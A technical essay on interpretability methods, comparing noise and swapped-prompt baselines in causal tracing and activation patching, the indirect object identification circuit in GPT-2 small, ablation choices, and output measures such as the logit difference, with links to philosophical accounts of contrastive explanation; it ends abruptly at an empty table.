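Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the corruption. They added noise to the token after the subject as well, drew noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token vectors, and tried a uniform distribution. The pattern remained, but the effects were smaller. Noise at one standard deviation instead of three barely lowered the probability of the right answer, which left little to restore. But all of these variations used noise to corrupt the subject, so they couldn't show what would happen with a different readable subject.

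### Swapping the subject

Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts. The two prompts in a pair had different answers but the same number of tokens, so every position in one had a counterpart in the other. They paired "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", whose answer is "Kyoto". Other pairs were about the sport someone plays, the company that makes a product, or the continent a place belongs to. They used each prompt in turn as the clean prompt and as the corrupted one.

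They restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, much as in 2022. When they used another landmark instead, there was barely a peak, whether they measured probability or the logit difference. They also varied the number of adjacent layers restored, and the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with another landmark. GPT-2 large, a smaller model in the same family, showed a similar gap.

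Part of the original peak came from restoring several layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring layers together with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the peak from restoring layers together was 1.40 times the peak from the summed effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

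They suggest two reasons for the difference. Adjacent layers may jointly perform a step that none of them performs alone, as in the toy circuit where Z depends on having both X and Y. Restoring them together may also stop corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. In either case, the effect belongs to the whole group. Meng and colleagues plotted each ten-layer effect at the middle of its group, so the peak is easy to misread as the importance of one layer.

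Noise does not always exaggerate the results. Zhang and Nanda also gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, simple arithmetic problems. For addition and subtraction, replacing the two numbers with other numbers produced a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

In another task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to "45" or replaced it with "01". The two corruptions identified mostly different attention heads. Most of the heads found by replacement also appear in earlier studies of the task, while adding noise gave erratic results.

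### An unreadable subject and a different one

To explain the model's answer, causal tracing contrasts the landmark in the prompt with an unreadable subject, while Zhang and Nanda's version contrasts it with another landmark. The actual cause is the same in both, and only the cause-side contrast differs.

Noise removes the landmark's identity along with the information that the subject is a landmark, or even a name. Suppose that one component only detects landmarks, and responds by raising the logit of every city by the same amount. Noise would disrupt it, and restoring its clean activation would make "Seattle" more probable, along with "Rome" and "Kyoto". In causal tracing, the component would therefore appear to help recall where the Space Needle is. If the Colosseum replaced the Space Needle instead, patching would not detect the component, just as it does not detect the political-leader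 component in the Merkel example.

Components of this kind can't explain the whole gap, though. Raising every city's logit equally doesn't change the difference between "Paris" and "Kyoto", but Zhang and Nanda also found a much higher peak under noise when they measured the logit difference.

They suspect that noise also disrupts the model's normal processing. In ordinary use, the first layer receives vectors for real tokens, and a vector with this much noise added may not resemble any of them. Later layers may then receive inputs unlike any from training. The measured effect of restoring an activation could therefore come from reducing this disruption as well as from supplying the fact.

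Zhang and Nanda's evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some attention heads at the end of the prompt copy whichever name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads showed the same pattern with the names swapped. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the names, giving 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other.

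Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that normally determine where these heads attend. After replacement, this fully recovered the model's preference for the right name, with a score of 1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean run. After noise, the score reached only 0.49, so something else was still wrong in the noised run. This is good evidence about that task, but Zhang and Nanda call it tentative, and it doesn't show how much of the peak in factual recall has the same cause.

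*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of phrases that make a model change language, reports more direct signs of disruption. In 6 of 10 test cases, noise led the model to produce degenerate text such as repeated characters or fragments of code. The researchers repeated their main measurements with neutral words in place of noise, and their conclusions about the model's structure held. So noise can break a model's output without invalidating every result obtained with it, but a second baseline is needed to show which results hold.

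The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes still give the right answer. The experimenter therefore has to choose how unreadable to make the subject in the contrast case.

Using a second landmark also has a disadvantage, because it introduces a competing answer. If a researcher restores five layers from the Eiffel Tower run, the other layers still carry information about Kinkakuji and may favour "Kyoto". The probability of "Paris" could then stay low even if the restored layers carry the fact. This may explain some of the weaker peak, at least when probability is the measure.

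Even so, the second landmark is the better contrast for testing the 2022 hypothesis. Meng and colleagues wanted to find where the model recalls that a particular landmark is in its city. A component that responds identically to every landmark can't be where this happens, however much the model depends on it. Noise suits the broader question of what the model needs from the subject to answer at all.

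### The middle layers since 2022

Some later work supports the original picture without using noise. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the subject in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. They also set MLP or attention outputs to zero at the last subject token and examined which words the model associated with that position. They found that early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject there, and that attention heads in later layers usually extract the one that answers the prompt. The last subject token is still important in this account, but the answer is largely selected by attention rather than by the MLP layers.

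Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, found that the peak depends on how the model reaches its answer. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. They sorted prompts into memorised facts, answers based on such cues, and guesses, then ran causal tracing on each group in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Of the three groups, only memorised facts produced the clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. A mixture of all three also produced it, although about two thirds of its prompts came from the groups that didn't show it.

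This is the best evidence that the peak reflects more than the presence of a subject. The guessing prompts also had subjects, and the researchers added noise to those too. If the middle MLP layers responded only to the presence of a subject, the guesses should have shown a similar peak. The comparison isn't perfect, because models tend to be more confident about memorised facts, and Saynova and colleagues found that their results varied with the probability of the answer.

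The evidence for a link between tracing and editing is weaker. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then tried to overwrite each one at different layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that editing methods usually change. In a regression, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent of the variation in editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

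Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions. They got the closest match between the two by training the model to give the right answer to the noised prompt, an editing task closer to causal tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation than the choice of layer did. ROME's success therefore isn't evidence that the layer it rewrites originally stored the fact.

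Researchers have also disagreed about the role of attention. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar early MLP effects, but Qwen models, and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, showed larger effects in early attention layers. But holding those attention layers at their corrupted values changed little. Choe and colleagues concluded that this intervention hadn't suppressed attention enough. When they set the outputs to zero instead, attention again appeared more important.

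*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to the ROME study, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar result in GPT-J, where early attention also had a strong effect that barely depended on whether attention was held at its corrupted values. The paper suggests that early attention assembles the subject's name from its tokens and plays little part in recalling facts about the subject. Noise can't distinguish between these two roles, since it destroys the name and everything that follows from it. Swapping landmarks wouldn't fully distinguish between them either, because a head that assembles names passes on a different name in each run. The results for Qwen show that early attention matters to the answer, but not that it stores the fact.

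Researchers have continued to use noise. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses the Space Needle to illustrate how researchers locate facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the method to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and found the same site at the last subject token, with a weaker peak. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) combines noise on the subject with a logit difference between the true answer and a false one. It therefore contrasts the effect with a specific rival answer, but still contrasts the cause with an unreadable subject.

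*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends replacing a name with another of the same type for factual recall. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports that using a fitted constant instead of noise gives sharper localisation in GPT-2 XL.

Facts that change over time need another kind of contrast, because the right answer can change with the year while the subject stays the same. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied these facts in four models and found two parallel routes. In one, the model combines the year with the subject at the last subject token, and attention heads read the result from there. In the other, the last position in the prompt reads the year directly, and MLP layers at that position turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models used both routes for most questions.

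## Naming the right person: changing the baseline in GPT-2's best-studied circuit

To test how noise affects a model, Zhang and Nanda used sentences in which John gives Mary a book. This task is called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, and in 2024 Miller and colleagues called it the most studied circuit in any language model. Researchers have tested it with many baselines, and the choice of baseline affects both which components belong to the circuit and how well it scores.

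Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

### Twenty-six attention heads

A person could solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and giving the remaining one. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes.

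| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal where it was |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Do the same job using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The end of the prompt | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
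| Name mover | 3 | The end of the prompt | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The end of the prompt | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The end of the prompt | Contribute noticeably only after an ablation of the name movers |

The name movers are the heads whose attention Zhang and Nanda measured under noise. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John" because of the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. When Wang and colleagues replaced the information the S-inhibition heads pass on, the name movers attended more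 to the first "John".

The negative name movers lower the model's score for the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help by making the model's predictions less confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

They used path patching to find the circuit. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, whereas path patching changes it only for a chosen target, such as the logits or another head, and holds the remaining heads at their clean values. They started by finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back through the model.

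### Three unrelated names

The replacement values in this search came from sentences with the same template and three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. To test the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside it by replacing their outputs with averages over such sentences, computed separately for each template and position.

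This average removes information about which names appear, which one is repeated, and whether any is repeated. It keeps the sentence's grammar and the fact that a head is passing on a name. An average over ordinary sentences from the task would also have kept the fact that a name is repeated, because they all repeat one.

The circuit therefore helps explain why GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John" in a sentence with a repeated name rather than in one with three unrelated names. It leaves out whatever makes the model expect a name after "gave a drink to", since the model expects one in both kinds of sentence. It also leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues kept running. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but the model failed when they ablated all of them, so the 26 heads can't do the task alone.

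### Heads that seem to switch on

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Several heads that had contributed little before now contributed a lot. The negative name movers also suppressed the right answer less, and one began to promote it. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of the newly important heads as backups, although only four closely resemble name movers. They suggest that GPT-2 learned this redundancy from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

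Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another explanation. An ablation compares only two states of the model, so it can't distinguish a head that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change. They therefore changed activations by degrees. If an activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on a contrasting prompt, they set it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

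The activation has its clean value at λ = 1, its value on the contrasting prompt at λ = −1, and the midpoint of the two at λ = 0. On this view, the usual ablations make the same change by different amounts. Resample ablation with the contrasting prompt sets λ = −1, and averaging over the two prompts sets λ = 0. If a is 6 and a′ is 2, zero ablation sets λ = −2, which takes the activation well below its value on either prompt.

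In the GPT-2 small circuit, Ahmad and colleagues could measure the response of ten heads. For seven of them, the contribution to the right answer rose roughly linearly as λ fell. These heads already oppose the right answer in the intact model, and they oppose it less when the signal they respond to weakens, which looks like repair in an ablation.

That fits what Wang and colleagues saw in the negative name movers, but it doesn't explain the other three heads. In the newer models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the linear relationship no longer held beyond λ = −1. A zero ablation can fall in that range, so its effects may not follow the same rule.

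### Position and name

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on either the name itself or the position where it first appeared. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of all four heads from altered sentences into the original one. The table below lists the names in each altered sentence in order of appearance, and the logit difference is always "Mary" minus "John".

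| Names in the altered sentence | Repeated name | Where it first appears | Logit difference after patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary, John, John (unaltered) | John | Second | 3.55 |
| Anna, Tom, Tom | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | John | First | −0.99 |
| Tom, Anna, Tom | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Mary | First | −3.16 |

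Swapping the first two names isolates position. John still gives the drink, but his name now comes first, and patching from this sentence makes the model prefer "John". Using new names in the same pattern isolates name identity and lowers the logit difference by about a third. Replacing only the third name with "Mary" changes both signals and almost exactly reverses the original preference.

Wang and colleagues summarise the results as 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name. Each signal counts as 1 if it matches the original sentence and −1 if it points to the other person. An unrelated name counts as 0. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

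The choice of altered sentence matters even more for the duplicate token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads from sentences with the names in different positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they used different names in the same positions, the figure was less than 8 per cent. Someone who had tried only new names would have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

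Heimersheim and Nanda list similar corruptions, but one description doesn't match its example. They describe moving the names without changing who gives and who receives. Their example changes "John and Mary … John" to "Mary and John … Mary", which swaps the two people but keeps the repeated name first. The example isolates name identity, as their table says, but a sentence that fit the description would isolate position.

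Another option is to replace only the third name with a new one, as in "Mary and John … Anna". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses this corruption and attributes it to Wang and colleagues, who replaced all three names. Replacing only the third name removes the repetition but leaves Mary and John in place. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, patching would also miss components that act before the changed word, here the previous token heads. Replacing all three names changes the earlier activations too. It can reveal components that depend on position or name identity, but it doesn't isolate either one.

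Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend using small changes to work out what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes to confirm that a circuit is complete.

Zhang and Nanda changed the third name in two ways, by replacing it with the other name and by adding noise to it, and these also identified different heads. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time and looked for unusually large effects on the probability of the right answer. Replacement identified one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads, and neither of the two main duplicate token heads. Noise identified no name movers, two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head. Noise also made another duplicate token head, in the first layer, appear to harm the model's performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Every head either method identified was in the original circuit,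 but both missed many others.

The circuit can look much smaller under a different test. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced head outputs with values from sentences that differed only in the repeated name. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose replacement made GPT-2 small give the other sentence's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The smallest such set had three heads. Five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, each needed only two.

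This doesn't contradict the figure of 26. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a behaviour requires only a cross-section of its circuit, because later components recompute from the restored values. Preserving the behaviour while ablating everything else requires the whole circuit.

Different corruptions don't always lead to different mechanisms. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, detect repeated stretches of a sequence. It compares four corruptions in one such model, and all four led to the same core mechanism. The choice of corruption mainly affected how many components a circuit needed. This may be because all four disrupt the same property, the repetition, whereas the altered sentences about Mary and John differ in which property they change.

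### Scoring the same circuit again

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in a different way.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Values from single three-name sentences instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablating connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
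| Ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Averaging over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Computing a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

Single sentences may give lower scores because each introduces three specific names into the run, whereas an average over many sentences does not favour any particular name. The difference in scores was clear when Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads, but not statistically significant when they ablated connections.

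Ablating a connection, like path patching, changes only what one component receives from another. The original circuit specifies which heads feed into which, and at which positions, so Miller and colleagues consider ablating connections at those positions the best test of it. In that test, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. So the connections outside the circuit must, on balance, weaken the model's preference for the right name when they carry their normal values rather than values from three-name sentences.

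The order of averaging and dividing matters because some sentences have a very small logit difference. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues' method divides the circuit's average by the model's average, which gives 2/2.05, or about 98 per cent. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average 537.5 per cent.

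Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence in practice. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit also scored higher on sentences in which the repeated name came first. A good average can therefore combine sentences on which the circuit is too strong with others on which it is too weak.

Even with a fixed test, more than one circuit can score well. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their larger circuit was off by 0.46. They preferred the larger circuit because it matched the model better when they removed the same heads from both. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the larger circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, most of the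 original logit difference.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps define the task, and they make the same point with small transformers whose program is known. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation if that prediction is taken as given.

That is a good reason to choose replacement values to fit the question, but it doesn't justify every variation in the table. Some of the disagreement between scores comes from different contrasts, and some comes from the arithmetic. Changing the order of averaging doesn't change what the circuit is compared with, and a percentage of a number close to zero is too unstable to be a good measure.

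### The letter or the answer

Multiple-choice questions also let researchers separate two signals, because a model has to work out which option is correct and then give that option's letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt did this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used four-option questions, some of which only required the model to copy a colour from the prompt, while others tested school science.

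They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict information from an activation. At the line break after the last option, a probe could already identify the correct option in the middle layers, but in the text that introduces the answer, probes could do this reliably only in later layers.

The researchers then shuffled the letters, kept the options in the same order, and applied the probes without retraining them. At the line break, the probes still identified the position of the correct option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, they identified the letter but not the position. The researchers infer that the models first choose an option and later find its letter.

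For the patching experiments, they used one corrupted prompt that moved the correct letter and another that moved the correct content. They took the activation at the line break after an option and put it into either the option with the same content or the option with the same letter. In some runs they transferred the whole activation, and in others only the part that a probe used to recognise a correct option. They scored the results on the earlier scale, on which 1 means full restoration, but used only the clean answer's logit.

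| Model and corrupted prompt | Probe's part, same content | Probe's part, same letter | Whole activation, same content | Whole activation, same letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, letter moved | −0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama, content moved | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, letter moved | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, content moved | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The part of the activation that the probe used had a substantial effect only when the letters matched, whichever corrupted prompt the researchers used. For whole activations in Llama, the choice of corrupted prompt made a large difference: matching by content and matching by letter both worked when the letter moved, but matching by content worked much better when the content moved. The researchers would have missed this advantage if they had used only the first corrupted prompt. They describe it as a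 general result, but in Qwen matching by letter worked better when the content moved.

They also patched the information that their probes used to identify the winning option. This had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but a large effect at the opening bracket just before the answer. The patching therefore supports the second stage better than the first. The probes show that information about the choice is present early, but the researchers acknowledge that a probe can pick up something that merely accompanies the model's decision.

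### Zero and mean ablation across six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether broader conclusions about circuits depend on the ablation value. They studied six tasks, including indirect object identification, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They call a circuit consistent if the same components matter on different examples of a task, and specific if ablating it harms performance on that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

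For each example, they used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component from a corrupted prompt, and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consisted of the components they kept for at least half the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific. In the median case, the task's circuit contained 88.6 per cent of the components that mattered on a given example, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The neuron circuits were specific but not consistent, with a median of 3.9 per cent and a gap of 29.4 points.

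These gaps come from zero ablation. When Li and Subramani replaced the zeros with averages over corrupted prompts, the gaps were 1.6 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 points for neurons. The accuracy losses under the two methods were also closely correlated, at 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.86 for neurons. The finding about specificity therefore holds under both methods. The comparison can't test consistency, which depends only on which components the search selects and involves no ablation.

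It also doesn't test how the choice of corrupted prompt affects the search, since Li and Subramani ablated the same circuits both times. For indirect object identification, their corrupted sentences swap the two people, so every sentence still contains a repeated name. Averaging over these sentences preserves the information that a name is repeated, which Wang and colleagues deliberately removed.

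Changing the search method had a much larger effect on which components the circuits contained. When a second method was used to estimate importance, its circuits and the first method's circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. The first method's circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Both methods supported the contrast between heads and neurons, but they differed in which heads and neurons they identified as important.

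Indirect object identification was an exception to the finding about neurons, because ablating its neuron circuit left the models' accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani studied this further in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features. When they ablated the 256 features that mattered on at least half of the sentences, the model still got every answer right. When they ablated the most important features for each sentence, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name differ from one sentence to the next.

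## One verb form rather than another: the logit difference as a contrast on the effect

After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should predict "are", even though the nearest noun is singular, because the verb has to agree with "keys". The plural subject explains why a model predicts "are" rather than "is", but not why it predicts "are" rather than "were", which is also plural, or "in", which isn't a verb. These questions differ only in the alternative to "are", which is the contrast on the effect. In a patching experiment, the output measure supplies this contrast.

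### Facts and foils

In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen divided a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact to explain, the contrast class is a set of alternatives that did not happen, and the relevance relation determines what kind of information counts as an answer. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) discusses van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Adam's hunger may explain why he ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but not why he chose it over the other fruit. In the agreement example, the topic is the model's preference for "are" and the contrast class contains "is". A linguist might accept "because 'keys' is plural" as an answer, while an interpretability researcher wants to know which components produced the preference.

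Peter Lipton added a requirement for a good explanation of why one thing happened rather than another. Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* states it as the requirement to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the other not happening. Lipton's example is paresis, a disease that only people with late-stage syphilis develop. Jones rather than Smith got paresis because only Jones had syphilis. This is a good explanation even though most people with syphilis never get paresis.

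Sober objects that a single cause sometimes explains both why the fact happened and why the foil did not. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails, and heads and tails have no separate histories to compare. Language models are more like the coin, since one attention head can raise the logit of "are" and lower that of "is" by adding a single vector to the residual stream.

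Sober therefore proposes instead that the explanation must describe what caused the fact and prevented the foil, and that those causes must make the fact more probable than the foil. Suppose someone draws a green ball from an urn in which 20 per cent of the balls are green and the rest are red. The contents of the urn explain why the ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red. Similarly, if a model gives "are" a probability of 80 per cent and "is" 20 per cent, and someone samples "is", the probabilities don't explain why the model produced "is" rather than "are". Patching studies usually avoid this difficulty by explaining the model's preference instead of a single sample.

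In *Explanation and determination* (2011), Gijsbers points out that "rather than" covers two kinds of comparison. It can compare separate cases, as in Jones rather than Smith becoming ill, where both could have become ill. It can also compare incompatible outcomes of one case, as in eating the apple rather than throwing it away. Activation patching uses both kinds. The prompts "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" are separate cases, while the next words "are" and "is" are incompatible outcomes for each prompt.

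It is less clear that every explanation needs a foil, and Sober doesn't assume so. Gijsbers (2018) argues that contrastive explanations are fragments of a fuller explanation that has no foil. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explained why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening. Someone who asks why he saw *Jumpers*, with no alternatives in mind, wants to know everything that made a difference, and Gijsbers thinks nobody can answer that completely. Similarly, some output measures for language models compare two tokens, while others compare the whole output.

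### Why the logit difference is a log odds

Write a for the logit of "are", i for the logit of "is", and Z for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The softmax function then gives

P(are) = e^a / Z and P(is) = e^i / Z.

Dividing the first by the second cancels Z, and taking the logarithm gives

log(P(are) / P(is)) = a − i.

The left-hand side is the log odds of "are" against "is". The logit difference therefore compares only these two tokens, and no other token's logit affects it. A difference of 1 means that "are" is e (about 2.7) times as probable as "is", whether the two together have 90 per cent of the probability or 1 per cent.

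Philosophers have proposed something similar. Hitchcock suggested in 1999 that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P on the assumption that one of the two is true. If the next word is either "are" or "is", the probability of "are" is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−i)), where a and i are the two words' logits. This probability depends only on the logit difference, so a component matters by Hitchcock's test exactly when it changes that difference. Sober objects that someone can ask why P rather than Q without ruling out other possibilities, but allowing for other next words doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of "are" and "is". Sober's own condition, that P must be more probable than Q, is met when the logit difference is above zero.

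### A component that raises both verb forms

Suppose a model can produce only three next tokens, "are", "is" and "in", whose logits start at 0, 1 and 2.5. "Is" starts higher than "are" because "cabinet" is singular. A verb component then adds 2 to both verb forms, and a number component adds 2 to "are" alone. The table shows the effect of removing each component.

| Network | Logits of "are", "is", "in" | Probability of "are" | Logit difference, "are" minus "is" | Top token | KL divergence from full network |
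| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 4, 3, 2.5 | 63% | 1 | are | 0 |
| Without verb component | 2, 1, 2.5 | 33% | 1 | in | 0.36 |
| Without number component | 2, 3, 2.5 | 19% | −1 | is | 0.47 |

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence in the last column measures how far the altered network's probabilities, Q, are from the full network's, P. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all tokens, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

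The verb component raises the probability of "are" from 33 to 63 per cent but leaves the logit difference at 1, so it counts as a cause if we measure probability but not if we measure the logit difference. The two components are equally important if we look only at the logit of "are", since each adds 2 to it. Both also change the top token.

All of these results are correct. The verb component helps explain why the model predicts "are" rather than "in". A logit difference with "in" as the foil would show this, because removing the component lowers that difference from 1.5 to −0.5. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it leaves out components like this one, for example a head that raises the logits of all names in the task where John gives Mary a drink.

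The measure matters only for components that the patch affects. With "The key to the cabinet" as the corrupted prompt, the verb component may do the same thing in both runs, in which case patching it has no effect under any measure.

### The contrast behind each measure

| Measure | What it compares "are" with | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | All other tokens, weighted by their probabilities | The same change in a logit can have a large or a tiny effect |
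| Single logit | An arbitrary zero | It also picks up components that raise many logits together |
| Logit difference | "Is" | It can rise because "is" falls |
| KL divergence | No foil; it compares all the probabilities with those of the clean run | It includes changes that have nothing to do with agreement |
| Accuracy | Whichever other token scores highest | It registers nothing until the top token changes |

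A probability corresponds to the question "why 'are' rather than anything else?" In his earlier work, Gijsbers thought that any why-question with no explicit foil could be read this way. KL divergence is closer to the question about everything that made a difference.

A single logit has no natural zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda say that using one as the measure tends to work in practice, and that it helps to shift the logits so that their mean is zero. The measure then compares "are" with the average token. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses log probabilities instead because raw logits can vary in scale between conditions. Like a logit difference, a log probability doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit, but it depends on the whole vocabulary rather than only on "are" and its foil.

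Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Their main argument is that components add vectors to the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but not to a probability. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have added to the logits.

They also warn of a false positive. In the corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that only damages the model makes its predictions more even, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and raises the logit difference, as if the patch had restored the right answer. They recommend checking the two answers separately, which in the agreement example would show whether "are" rose or "is" fell.

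Accuracy hides partial effects. If ten components each contribute a little to "are", only the one that happens to push it into first place appears to matter. For this reason, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which patches single directions within an activation, mainly reports how much the logit difference falls rather than how often the answer flips. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy is better suited to confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether the circuit gets the answer right.

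*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) splits the effect of changing an internal direction into three factors. The first, capacity, predicts the size of the KL divergence the change will cause, and the other two concern the concept under study. An intervention can therefore change the output a great deal without changing it in the way the researcher is studying.

### When a probability has no room to fall

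Zhang and Nanda found that measuring effects by probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a negative name mover's clean activation should lower this further, but a probability can't go below zero, so it could fall by at most 0.03 on average.

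A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for probability meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022, so probability missed it, while the logit difference and KL divergence both detected it. When the corruption used three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer was only 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, while the logit difference still detected both.

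The measure also affects where a fact seems to be stored. For prompts about landmarks and other subjects, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLP layers at the subject's last token and compared the total with the total for the middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
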